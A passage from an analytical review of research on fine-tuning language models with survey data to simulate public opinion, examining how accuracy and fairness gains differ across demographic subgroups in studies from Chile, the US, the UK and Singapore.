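| GPT-4 | 85 | 62 | 61 | 52 |
| Random forest | 92 | 90 | 70 | 97 |

Abeliuk and colleagues used a random forest, a conventional statistical model, to estimate how predictable each population is. It predicted Chileans about as well as Americans, or better, which suggests that the language models do worse on Chileans because they were trained on too little Chilean text. However, they fitted the forest to the same people it then predicted, so it could partly memorise their answers, as it seems to have done in scoring 97% on Chilean views of abortion. Some of the gap between the countries may therefore reflect weaker party loyalties in Chile, not only a shortage of Chilean training text.

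Differences within each country are more informative about marginalised groups. In Chile, Llama-13b's odds of a correct prediction were about 40% lower for people with little education than for highly educated people, and about 32% lower for older adults than for young ones. Predictions were also less accurate for women and religious people, but this deficit was concentrated among religious women. Accuracy for non-religious women and for religious men did not differ clearly from accuracy for non-religious men, so an audit of gender alone would have wrongly attributed the deficit to women in general. Predictions were not clearly less accurate for Indigenous people.

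In the United States, low income reduced the odds of a correct prediction by about 39% compared with high income, while gender and race made no clear difference on their own. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* describes left-leaning American women as particularly badly affected in its discussion, but its regression table shows that the model predicted them unusually well.

Abeliuk and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on two other rounds of the Chilean poll, leaving out the questions they tested it on. Accuracy rose from 69% to 71% for the presidential vote, but fell from 52% to 50% for abortion and from 65% to 63% for a constitutional referendum, so a large shortfall in an audit does not guarantee a large gain from training.

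### What ordinary post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and write the kind of reply that raters prefer. Social scientists usually work with models only after this stage, which affects whom the models represent. In Santurkar and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's base model davinci matched very conservative Americans (0.772) and liberals (0.774) about equally well. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, matched both groups less well, and it matched liberals (0.721) better than very conservative Americans (0.661).

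Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 base models with their instruction-trained versions. Adding profiles improved the base models' match with human raters for every group, including Black women. But the base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five ratings. The instruction-trained models still matched human raters better overall, by 0.077 before any profile was added. Instruction training seems to have improved the models' general reading of a text but made them worse at adjusting to a particular group.

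*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models to see what post-training removes. In the first experiment, prompts assigned the model the role of someone who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as a gay person giving an opinion of straight people. A third of the prompts specified dislike. About a third of the base models' replies contained something negative, compared with about 9% of the post-trained models' replies. The post-trained models were also about 20 percentage points less likely to express the attitude specified in the prompt.

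In the second experiment, the models took on the profiles of 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. The base models described the parties more negatively than the respondents had, and the post-trained models described them less negatively. The respondents and the base models were both harsher on Republicans than on Democrats. Post-training greatly reduced this difference, which may be desirable in an assistant but would lead researchers to underestimate hostility between groups. However, the post-trained models were closer to the respondents in how often they mentioned social groups, and they followed the instructions better. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither type of model is always better.

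*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training consistently made models worse at predicting human responses in a dataset called Psych-201, across model families and sizes. A fair test of survey fine-tuning should therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the base model as well as the post-trained assistant. Otherwise, some of the apparent gain may only be recovery of accuracy lost in post-training.

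### Frontier models in 2026

Most of these audits used models that are now old or small, but audits of newer ones have found similar problems. According to *Necessary for What?* (2026), evaluations have found that simulated respondents can approximate overall opinion while misrepresenting how views vary among individuals and between groups. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 640 personas simulated with GPT-6-sol answered eight questions. The share choosing a given option differed from the real population's by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. The average gap was between 23 and 31 points for all the models tested, including DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Reweighting the GPT-6-sol personas to match the survey's mix of sex, age, education and region made little difference. *The conditional superiority of fast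 silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and recommends using simulated samples "only with great caution".

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 group differences in recent opinion surveys that were too large to be sampling noise. For 14–20% of these groups, the models predicted exactly the national figure, a mild form of flattening. Where they predicted a difference, they got its direction right 87–88% of the time, and their predicted distributions misplaced only about 6% of answers on average.

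The difference between the Opus models' results and GPT-6-sol's may come more from the task than from the models. The Opus models estimated percentages for a whole group, whereas each GPT-6-sol persona answered as one person, and personas with similar profiles can easily all pick the same option. The questions and populations also differed. Even in the European test, a statistical model based on demographics got 76.8% of the directions right, compared with 79.3–82.9% for the Opus models when an unmoved answer counts as half right. Survey fine-tuning therefore has to outperform a simple statistical model as well as the original language model.

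## Experiments with American and British survey data

The strongest evidence that survey fine-tuning helps every group comes from American opinion polls. Suh and colleagues used SubPOP, a dataset of about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers, to train four open models: two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B and the much larger Llama-3-70B. The training set had 3,229 Pew questions. They tested the models on about 500 questions outside that set from OpinionQA, a collection of contentious questions that Santurkar and colleagues had taken from other waves of the same Pew panel. They also used 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

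### Predicting opinion polls

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the models' predictions and the 22 groups' real answers. "Prompt only" means the model without fine-tuning, prompted with the best of three persona formats.

| Model | OpinionQA, prompt only | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, prompt only | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
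| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Training reduced the distance by 32–40% on OpinionQA and by 39–42% on the General Social Survey. Suh and colleagues give a maximum of 46% in their abstract, but the highest figure that follows from these averages is 42%. A guess that gives every option equal probability has a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA, while a fresh sample of real respondents has a distance of about 0.031. Llama-2-7B was hardly better than guessing when it was only prompted, but after training it was almost as good as a model ten times its size.

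The General Social Survey result is more persuasive than the Pew result. The researchers screened for nearly identical wording, but Pew's training and test questions still share a house style and some topics, such as gender and leadership. The gains were at least as large on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation writes, so the models had not merely learned Pew's style.

Training on a community's writing did not have the same effect. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, fine-tunes several models on text from different communities and has another model combine their answers. With this method, the model's top answer was wrong on 55.6% of OpinionQA questions, down from 72.7%. But its distance was 0.285, far worse than guessing, because it put too much probability on one option.

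Suh and colleagues got worse results when they trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on survey data than when they trained the base model, especially on the General Social Survey. Meta had already trained the chat version to be an assistant, and before survey training it tended to put most of its probability on a single letter, such as "A", whatever the question.

More training data would improve the results only slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72–78% of the improvement gained from the full set. The researchers estimate from the trend that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07, which is still more than twice the distance for a fresh human sample. SubPOP's training questions came from 53 Pew surveys, and Pew runs about 20 a year, so its panel would take more than 60 years to supply that much.

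### How evenly the gains were shared in SubPOP

Training improved results for all 22 groups. For Llama-2-7B, it closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the untrained model's distance for each group and the noise level, with a mean of 46.7% and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Suh and colleagues think the gains were similar across groups because every group had the same number of training examples. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second model on unequal data.

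The model also improved for groups whose labels were not in its training data. SubPOP's training data does not divide people by age, yet training closed an average of 44.7% of the gap for four age groups and 43.1% for another set of unlabelled groups. However, people in these groups had contributed to the training data under other labels. Americans over 65, for example, were included as Protestants, Southerners and Republicans.

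Before training, distances for 19 groups defined by age, education, ideology or party ranged from 0.144 for high-school graduates to 0.208 for very conservative people. After training, they ranged from 0.092 to 0.115. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups therefore fell from 0.064 to 0.023, or from 38% of the mean distance to 23%. It also narrowed in both absolute and relative terms within each of the four characteristics. Sampling noise is low for all these groups and cannot account for the change.

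The likely reason is that the model made little use of the group label before fine-tuning. Suh and colleagues tested this by comparing one group's real answers with the model's predictions for another. The further apart two groups are in education, the more their real answers differ. Llama-2-7B's predictions showed this pattern only after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data labelled only two education groups. A model that ignores labels does worst on groups with unusual opinions, such as very conservative people, so these groups have the most to gain when it learns to use the labels.

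People over 65, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found to be poorly represented, were still the worst predicted of the 19 groups after training, but their distance fell considerably, from 0.195 to 0.115. The distance for people who had not finished high school fell from 0.161 to 0.101. The calculation leaves out race and religion, where the measured distances vary more, partly because of noise in the smallest groups. Suh and colleagues also leave open whether the model represents people who belong to several groups at once, such as older Black women.

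### Predicting the results of experiments

Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210 from a public archive of survey experiments on representative American samples. An AI agent read each study's files and wrote code to match every response to what the participant had seen. It succeeded for 210 of 321 studies, and the researchers chose not to correct its work by hand. They trained models on 170 of the 210 studies and tested them on the other 40.

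The paper exists in versions with different headline figures. The abstract in the conference proceedings says that the best model's predictions were 36% closer to the human distributions than those of its starting model, Qwen2.5-14B, and 15% closer than GPT-4o's. A revised preprint gives 26% and 13%, which match its detailed results for the 40 test studies:

| Model and method | Normalised accuracy (%) | Wasserstein distance |
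|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, direct question | 70.3 | 0.219 |
| Llama-3-8B, asked to reason first | 69.8 | 0.174 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 69.1 | 0.153 |
| Llama-3-8B after DPO | 72.6 | 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, direct question | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, asked to reason first | 72.7 | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after SFT | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after DPO | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o, direct question | 72.9 | 0.174 |
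| GPT-4o with five examples | 73.2 | 0.161 |
| Uniform guess | 61.2 | 0.203 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced Llama's distance by 30% but slightly lowered its accuracy on individuals. DPO raised accuracy but reduced the distance only half as much. The accuracy measure rewards safe guesses near the middle of the scale, so the loss of accuracy under supervised fine-tuning isn't necessarily a fault. Kolluri and colleagues found that in 30% of cases in the test studies, always predicting the midpoint scored better than sampling from the real distribution of answers.

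The spread of the answers fits this explanation. On a common scale, the standard deviation was 0.192 for the human responses, 0.195 for Llama after supervised fine-tuning and 0.154 for GPT-4o. The models' standard deviations were therefore about 1.02 and 0.80 times the human figure, respectively. But these figures pool all the test responses, so they do not rule out flattening within subgroups. A model could match the overall spread by varying its answers across questions while giving everyone in a subgroup the same answer to each question.

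The 30% improvement also looks larger because both open models started out slightly worse than a uniform guess when asked directly. Asking Llama to reason before answering, with no training, reduced its distance from 0.219 to 0.174, and supervised fine-tuning was 12% better than that. For Qwen, training was 9% better than a reasoning prompt. The trained Qwen model was 6% better than GPT-4o with five examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the study doesn't show whether small trained models would also beat current frontier models.

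Training helped much more when the model had already seen part of the same study. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama on three-quarters of the conditions in each study (the versions of the material that participants saw) and tested it on the rest. Its distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077, or to 0.063 when the training examples included written reasoning. Both are below 0.090, their estimate of how closely a second human sample would match the first. A model can do better than a second sample because it learns from thousands of responses across conditions, while a small human sample is noisy. When they held out questions instead of conditions, the distance fell less, from 0.224 to 0.125, and DPO left it unchanged.

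A researcher with a pilot study may need few participants to fine-tune a model. In studies included in the training data, most of the improvement came from the first 10% of participants. DPO on that 10% raised accuracy for other people in the same studies from 71% to 75%. But these results are averages over all participants. In a typical sample, 10% might include only a few people from a small minority, and a model could stop improving on average well before it had learned much about them.

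### Whether the gaps in SocSci210 narrowed

Kolluri and colleagues also compared Llama's distance for different demographic subgroups before and after supervised fine-tuning. In their headline figures, the average distance fell by 28.5% and the gap between subgroups fell by 10.6%, so even these figures would mean that the gap widened relative to the average distance.

But the subgroup results in the paper's appendix do not support even the 10.6%. The next table shows, for 12 characteristics in those results, the distance for the worst-predicted subgroup minus the distance for the best-predicted one.

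| Characteristic | Gap before | Gap after | Worst-predicted subgroup after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.021 | 0.017 | Leaning Democrat |
| Ideology | 0.058 | 0.059 | Extremely conservative |
| Household size | 0.059 | 0.065 | 9 to 20 people |
| Age | 0.016 | 0.020 | 65 and over |
| Education | 0.026 | 0.033 | Less than high school |
| Income | 0.123 | 0.157 | $150,000–175,000 |
| Employment | 0.025 | 0.036 | Temporarily laid off |
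| Telephone | 0.037 | 0.058 | No telephone |
| Metropolitan area | 0.009 | 0.015 | Outside one |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.018 | Women |
| Marital status | 0.028 | 0.052 | Separated |
| Type of housing | 0.046 | 0.097 | Boat, RV or van |

The gap grew for every characteristic except party. Averaged over the 12 characteristics, it rose by more than a third, from 0.038 to 0.052. Among Hispanic, white, multiracial and "other" respondents, it rose from 0.021 to 0.025.

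The subgroup improvements average about 28%, in line with the reported 28.5%, but the reported 10.6% reduction in the gap between subgroups is inconsistent with the subgroup results under the paper's own definition of the gap. The 10.6% figure may come from a different calculation. For example, the average of the gaps on each question could fall even as the gap between the subgroups' averages grew. But the paper describes no such calculation, and without an explanation the figure is poor evidence that disparities narrowed.

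The distance fell for every subgroup, even where the gap between subgroups widened. The reductions ranged from 9% for people who lean Democrat to 70% for people with incomes under $5,000. The income gap grew because the model became especially good at predicting the poorest respondents. The four lowest income brackets, all below $20,000, had the largest reductions, at 55–70%. Richer people gained much less, with a reduction of 23% for those with incomes of $150,000–175,000, for example. Without the four lowest brackets, the gap falls slightly, from 0.052 to 0.048.

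The results for the poorest respondents are strange, though. After training, the distance for people with incomes under $5,000 was 0.040, far below 0.125, the researchers' estimate of the best possible score on the test studies as a whole. Small groups usually have larger distances because of noise. One explanation is that the studies recorded income in different ways, so the lowest brackets appear in only a few of them, perhaps ones with predictable answers. The figures for race and gender may also cover different studies. Before training, the distance was 0.268 for white respondents but only 0.191 for women and 0.181 for men. White people are a majority of Americans, so such a large difference would otherwise be surprising. Some of the gaps between groups may therefore come from differences in how hard the studies were to predict.

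Sampling noise could also have widened some gaps. It hardly affects the average measured error when a model's predictions are far from the truth, because it is as likely to reduce the error as to increase it. But when the predictions are close, noise in either direction tends to increase the measured error. Suppose a model is 20 percentage points off on a yes/no question for two groups, and training reduces this to 5 points for both. For a group with thousands of respondents, the measured error will be about 20 points before training and 5 after. For a group of 25, it will average about 20 before and 9 after. The gap grows from almost nothing to 4 points, even though the model improved equally for both groups. This may explain much of the change for separated people, people who had been laid off and people living in boats or vans.

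Noise is less likely to explain the gender result, because the samples contain roughly as many women as men. The distance fell by 36% for men and 30% for women, so a small gap in men's favour nearly doubled. The gap between people inside and outside metropolitan areas also grew by about three-quarters. After training, the worst-predicted subgroups for age and education were older people and people who had not finished high school. These are among the groups that survey fine-tuning is supposed to help. Predictions for them improved, but less than for the groups that the model already predicted better or, for education, less than for high-school graduates.

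Fine-tuning on SubPOP reduced disparities by education and age, whereas fine-tuning on SocSci210 increased them. With SubPOP, the education gap fell from 0.030 to 0.014 and the age gap from 0.044 to 0.022. With SocSci210, both gaps grew by a fifth or more. The training data may explain the difference, because Suh and colleagues gave each group equal weight, while Kolluri and colleagues trained on individual participants in whatever numbers the studies had recruited. Measurement may also explain it, because experiments split their samples among several conditions, leaving few people in each subgroup, whereas thousands of people answer the same question in a Pew survey. The two projects also used different models and questions, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison which of these factors matters most.

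### AlignSurvey

AlignSurvey makes the broadest claim about fairness, that training on social data improves it along with performance. Lin and colleagues trained three small open models, versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen, first on their large international collection of interviews and surveys, then on the specific surveys used in the tests.

On the American General Social Survey, the trained models chose a respondent's exact answer about 51% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. The untrained versions of Llama and Mistral were right only 1.6% and 3.2% of the time. Since the researchers reduced rating scales to three or four options, random guessing should score at least 25% on those questions. The untrained models must therefore have failed mostly at the answer format, which required both the letter and the text of an option. Much of the apparent gain from training reflects learning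 that format.

The tests were also easier than those for SubPOP. Half of the test respondents had combinations of traits that did not occur in the training data. The other half appeared there, but with answers to different questions. In both cases, the model would normally have seen other people's answers to the same question, so it could do well by learning the most common answer. Lin and colleagues compared their models only with other language models, not with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

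Removing one stage of training at a time showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the second. On a Chinese questionnaire about local government and public services, the fully trained Mistral model was right 55% of the time, with a distance of 0.067 from the real distribution. Removing the first stage changed these figures only slightly, to 53% and 0.077, but removing the second lowered accuracy to 36% and raised the distance to 2.18, about the same as for the untrained model. The first stage did little by itself, even though it included Chinese surveys on similar subjects. This result weakens the idea that training on general social-science data makes a model more representative, although SubPOP's success on the General Social Survey suggests that training can carry over from one survey to another.

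The main evidence on fairness is a chart of the Qwen model's accuracy for different groups in China. The model had to predict whether an interviewee's attitude to a topic was positive, neutral or negative. Overall accuracy rose from 37%, close to chance, to 57%. According to Lin and colleagues, the gains were especially large for rural people, those aged 76 or over, the self-employed, and people with low or middle incomes, which narrowed the gaps with more advantaged groups.

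Some of these groups are far too small to support the claim. The interview dataset contains 161 interviews. In the project's larger questionnaire data, only 12 of 6,043 records come from people aged 76 or over and 10 from the self-employed, and the interviews are unlikely to include many more. With 12 answers, one more correct prediction raises accuracy by 8 percentage points. The rural result is more credible because rural people make up 45% of the questionnaire records.

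The chart also measures accuracy, which can improve even as predictions become less varied. For the same task, Lin and colleagues compared the spread of predicted attitudes within demographic groups with the real spread. The distance between the two was 0.372 for the untrained Qwen model with three examples in its prompt, slightly closer than the trained model's 0.385. Llama showed the same pattern, and the two methods were almost equal for Mistral. Compared with giving examples, training improved predictions of individual attitudes but not the representation of differences within groups.

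### An early British study

The main British evidence is older and much weaker. In *Designing Domain-Specific Large Language Models* (2024), Haocheng Lin, who was not involved in AlignSurvey, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on the UK Household Longitudinal Study. That survey has followed about 40,000 households since 2009. The test was ten questions about the environment. Fine-tuning reduced the average KL divergence between the models' answers and the survey's from 0.163 to 0.114, and reduced a chi-square measure of the mismatch by 21.5%.

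Before fine-tuning, the models greatly overstated how green people were. In the survey, about 10% of people agreed that they would pay more for environmentally friendly products. GPT-4o predicted 37% before fine-tuning and 13% afterwards. It also predicted that 40% of people would report living with pollution before fine-tuning and 8% afterwards, compared with 3.5% in the survey. These are large corrections to a real bias, but they concern the population as a whole. Lin describes a training method with explicit terms for fairness and bias but does not report error by group. It is also hard to see how an outside researcher could have added such terms to the training of GPT-4o, because OpenAI does not release the model's weights.

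The profiles were unreliable too. The variable for a person's highest qualification was inapplicable in 97% of cases, so Lin filled in the missing values. In the resulting sample, 7% of people had a university degree, against 51% in a YouGov survey. To increase the number of people from underrepresented groups, such as rural residents, Lin created artificial respondents by blending the records of real ones, which balanced the numbers but added no real person's opinions.

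The only comparison between groups concerns carbon taxes. After fine-tuning, predicted support among people with high incomes rose from 65% to 82%, and predicted opposition among people with low incomes rose from 35% to 55%. Lin presents this as a more realistic picture of how income affects opinion, but gives no survey figures for either group, so the model may have learned a real difference between rich and poor or exaggerated one.

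## Experiments that ask which subgroups gain

Training on SubPOP narrowed the gaps between groups. Kolluri and colleagues report that training on SocSci210 narrowed them by 10.6%, though the detailed results in their appendix do not match that figure. Tan and colleagues made who benefits one of their three research questions, while the other two projects focused mainly on other things. They chose Singapore because it has a Chinese majority, sizeable Malay and Indian minorities and several large religions, so one national survey covers groups with quite different values.

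### Fine-tuning on Singapore's subgroups

The researchers took 214 questions from the WVS and recorded the most common answer to each in 98 subgroups. Some subgroups share one trait, such as Muslims, and others share two, such as Muslim women. The most common answer often differs between subgroups. For example, when asked how worried they were about a war involving their country, women aged 35 and over most often said "very much", while younger women and men of every age most often said "not much". The researchers trained seven small open models on 50 of the subgroups, with 214 examples per subgroup, and tested them on the other 48, which combine age with ethnicity, age with religion, or ethnicity with religion. None of those pairings appeared as a label in the training data.

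Average accuracy on the unseen combinations rose by 17.4 percentage points, from 45.0% to 62.4%. Phi-4-mini gained only 3 points, while Sailor2-8B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, gained 36.4, rising from 35.6% to 72.0%. Five of the seven trained models beat GPT-4.1, which scored 57.4% without this training.

This test is easier than it sounds, because it holds back combinations of labels from training, but not questions or people. The models had already trained on the same 214 questions, and Chinese Buddhists' answers had counted towards the most common answers of two training subgroups, Chinese people and Buddhists. A model could do well by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each question and ignoring the persona. On 49 of the questions, every subgroup has the same most common answer, so the persona makes no difference.

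The trained models averaged 63.9% accuracy on the subgroups they had trained on, and were almost as accurate on the new combinations of traits. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to build a persona from its separate traits. The result would look much the same if the models mostly ignored the traits. Comparing the models with a rule that always gives the country's most common answer would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers compare them only with GPT models.

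Part of the gain also came from models that stopped refusing to answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B refused all 98 times it was asked how justifiable homosexuality is and all 98 times it was asked about a man beating his wife, but after training it refused no questions.

### How one gap can narrow while another widens

In the results of Tan and colleagues, the normalised range (the gap between subgroups as a share of the highest score) fell from 0.240 to 0.179 for accuracy. For normalised error, it rose by 0.056, from 0.280 to 0.336. Three of the test subgroups show how both can happen:

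| Subgroup | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay, 35–44 | 38.1% | 56.9% | 0.311 | 0.199 |
| Indian, 35–44 | 40.7% | 60.7% | 0.307 | 0.182 |
| Chinese, 25–34 | 48.5% | 67.7% | 0.239 | 0.145 |

The accuracy gap between the Malay and Chinese subgroups hardly changed in points, from 10.4 before training to 10.8 after, but it fell from 21% to 16% of the higher score. The gap in error shrank from 0.072 to 0.054 but grew from 23% to 27% of the higher error. The model's error fell by 36% for the Malay subgroup, 39% for the Chinese subgroup and 41% for the Indian subgroup, which had started with almost the same error as the Malay subgroup.

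The widening gap that Tan and colleagues report is therefore relative. They divided the 98 subgroups into ten sets, such as the six age groups or the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity. When scores are averaged over the seven models, the absolute gap in error narrowed in seven of these sets and widened for sex, sex combined with age, and ethnicity.

Ethnicity is the clearest case of unequal gains, because the gap widened on every measure:

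| Ethnic group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 41.1% | 60.9% | 0.307 | 0.191 | 38% |
| Indian | 44.6% | 66.2% | 0.288 | 0.166 | 42% |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 66.6% | 0.279 | 0.157 | 44% |

Predictions for Malays were the worst before fine-tuning and improved the least. Predictions for Indians improved nearly as much as those for the Chinese, even though the survey included only 190 Indians compared with 236 Malays, so sampling noise does not explain the smaller gain for Malays.

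However, among the eight combinations of ethnicity and religion, a minority, Indian Hindus, had the largest gain. The model's accuracy for them rose from 44.3% to 66.9%, almost level with Chinese Protestants, who had started with the highest accuracy. Chinese Buddhists, the largest subgroup with 517 respondents, ended with the lowest accuracy, at 62.1%.

Older people fared worse, as they did in both American projects. Error fell by a third for people aged 65 and over, compared with 38% for those aged 25 to 34. It fell by only 29% for women aged 65 and over, from 0.298 to 0.213, and by 40% for men aged 25 to 34. After fine-tuning, women aged 65 and over were the worst predicted of the 12 combinations of sex and age.

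### What the most common answer leaves out

All of these figures measure how well a model predicts a subgroup's most common answer, so a model scores no higher for representing people who disagree with that answer. Training on the most common answer can also hide differences between subgroups. Tan and colleagues ranked 12 topics by how much the subgroups' most common answers differed, then ranked them again by the Wasserstein distance between the subgroups' full distributions of answers. Religious values came top both times, but the two rankings were almost uncorrelated overall (0.09). Political interest and participation ranked ninth by most common answer and second by distance. Subgroups differ considerably in how many people hold each view on that topic, and training on the most common answers discards most of this information. Science and technology ranked second by most common answer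 but tenth by distance, as small differences in opinion often changed which answer was most common.

The training transferred only weakly to conversation. In a second test, the models explained their persona's view in their own words, and another AI model judged each reply against one from GPT-4.1. The trained models' win rate for expressing the right values rose by an average of 2.2 points, and their overall win rate by 1.1 points. Only three of the seven models showed a clear overall improvement. Sailor2-8B, which had beaten GPT-4.1 by 15 points at picking the right number, won 25.5% of the overall comparisons, up from 21.7%. These results are averaged over all subgroups, so they do not show which subgroups benefited.

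Even the 2.2 points may be weak evidence about values, because the judge was lenient. In one published example, the models were given the persona of a Buddhist woman and asked whether the government should have the right to collect information about people without their knowledge. Buddhist women most often answered that it definitely should not. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B both generated arguments that it probably should, and the judge rated both replies as matching the women's view reasonably well. Across 100 comparisons, though, the judge agreed with human raters about values roughly as often as the raters agreed with each other.

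### Training on a small pilot sample

Few researchers have thousands of survey responses to train on, but many run a small pilot study. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tested fine-tuning on pilot-sized samples, using an unpublished dataset that GPT-4.1 could not have seen. The data came from 929 American adults who played robbers choosing between two beaches where a queen kept treasure. The queen announced where she had put new security, but she could be lying. Players estimated the chances that the security was at the first beach only, the second only, or both, and then robbed a beach or gave up. The game had eight versions, with different announcements and treasure values.

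Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave very uniform answers. It produced only 19 different combinations of the three estimates across 929 simulated players, each with a real player's demographic profile, while the human players produced 340. The researchers then fine-tuned it on data from about 30 people, a quarter of those who played one version. The number of combinations rose to 374 when they chose the 30 at random, and to 244 when they balanced the sample by ethnicity.

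Random noise would also add variety, so the researchers checked the fit with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. Fine-tuning at least halved this distance for every ethnic group. The simulated players' choices also became more sensible. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 almost always robbed the beach it predicted was most likely to be protected, while people did so only 24.7% of the time. After training on a quarter of the players from all eight versions, it did so 23.8% or 24.4% of the time, depending on the sampling method.

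To draw the balanced samples, the researchers picked one person from each ethnic category in turn until they had enough. Balanced sampling did not reliably improve the fit for minority participants compared with random sampling, and the fit was best for White participants under both methods. Sampling noise in the smaller groups probably explains some of the White advantage. It is less likely to explain why balanced sampling did not reliably help, because the researchers compared both kinds of model with the same people's answers.

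Sample size is a more likely reason, since a sample of 30 people includes only a handful from each ethnic category. Ethnicity may also have little to do with how people think about robbing beaches. In a separate test, adding demographic information barely improved the fit, and a model cannot learn group differences that hardly exist, even from a balanced sample. The result might be different for questions about policing or religion.

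Balanced sampling did help in other ways. It tended to make the simulated players' choices more consistent with their beliefs, and it better reproduced the original study's statistical results at each of the three sample sizes. The original regressions had 22 coefficients, 13 of them statistically significant. Even the best model, trained on balanced samples from four versions, recovered only 10 of the 13 with the right sign, and it also found three significant effects absent from the human data. The model trained on 30 randomly chosen people recovered none. Wang, Hunt and colleagues therefore recommend using such models to refine a questionnaire or plan a sample size, but advise against using them in place of participants.

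### Learning about a group or recognising a person

When fine-tuning on individuals' responses improves predictions, the model may have learned the habits of individual people rather than patterns shared by a group, because a detailed demographic profile may identify a single person. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, designed an experiment to detect this. They combined five datasets in which people in the United States had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The combined data contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people.

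The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to predict each person's rating, and varied the information it received about the rater. One version received only the text. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received an arbitrary ID number instead of these details, and a fourth received both the details and the ID number. They trained each version 30 times per task to make sure that small differences were real.

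When the test used new texts but raters the model had seen in training, demographic details improved the predictions on all five tasks. Rater ID numbers improved them much more, and a model with both did no better than one with the ID number alone. When the test used new raters, for whom ID numbers can't help, demographic details barely improved on predictions from the text alone. They should help if the model has learned how different groups tend to rate, such as how older women rate emails for politeness.

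Orlikowski and colleagues compared familiar raters who had common profiles with those who had unique ones to find out what the model had learned. The gains came mainly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education nobody else shared, and there was no consistent gain for the most common profiles. In the offensiveness data, for instance, 17 raters were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his profile identifies him as well as an ID number would.

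This matters for marginalised groups because their members often have unique profiles in a dataset. The same data contain only one Black non-binary rater aged 18 to 24 with at most a high-school education. A model that recognises individuals will seem to improve most for people like this, which is the result a researcher trying to help small groups hopes for. But if someone asks the model how young Black non-binary people see a comment, the answer will reflect one person's ratings.

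Testing on entirely new respondents avoids the problem. AlignSurvey is partly exposed to it, because its training data include answers to other questions from half of its test respondents. SubPOP is much less exposed, because its training data contain only the answer shares of whole groups, not individual profiles.

*Beyond Demographics* leaves open the possibility that models can learn about groups. It scored predictions for new raters one person at a time, and a group difference that matters to a pollster may be nearly useless for guessing an individual's answer. If 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group agree with a statement, knowing someone's group raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to only 55%. The study compared whole distributions of ratings only for raters who were also in the training data. Its tasks also concern how people read a text, which may depend less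 on demographics than opinions about religion or taxes do.

The evidence from rating tasks is also mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein had earlier found demographic details more useful than ID numbers. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model with several specialised sub-networks and a component that chooses between them, based partly on the rater's demographics. On 107,620 comments rated for toxicity by 17,172 people, it had lower error than every other model tested in every demographic group. A fine-tuned Llama model given the same details as text did poorly on tasks where demographics predicted the ratings well, so model design may be part of the difficulty in using demographics.

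But the specialised model also learns a separate representation of each rater, and many raters appeared in both the training and test data. The overlap was 40% for toxicity and 85% to 92% for the other four datasets. Some of the model's success could therefore also come from recognising individual raters, though less of it on the toxicity data.

Learning about individuals has one clear benefit for representing groups. On texts that divided the raters, predictions came closest to the real spread of ratings when the model was given the raters' ID numbers. People with the same profile disagree, and a model that has learned from many of them separately can reproduce that disagreement, whereas a model given only the profile tends to predict the same answer for all of them. Learning about individuals could therefore reduce flattening, provided that the data include enough people from each group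 to show how much its members differ.

### Why balanced data may not equalise gains

Of these studies, only the one by Wang, Hunt and colleagues directly compared balanced with unbalanced training data from the same people. Tan and colleagues gave every subgroup the same number of examples, but the subgroups did not gain equally. They trained no model on an unbalanced set, so it is unclear whether unbalanced data would have made the gains even less equal.

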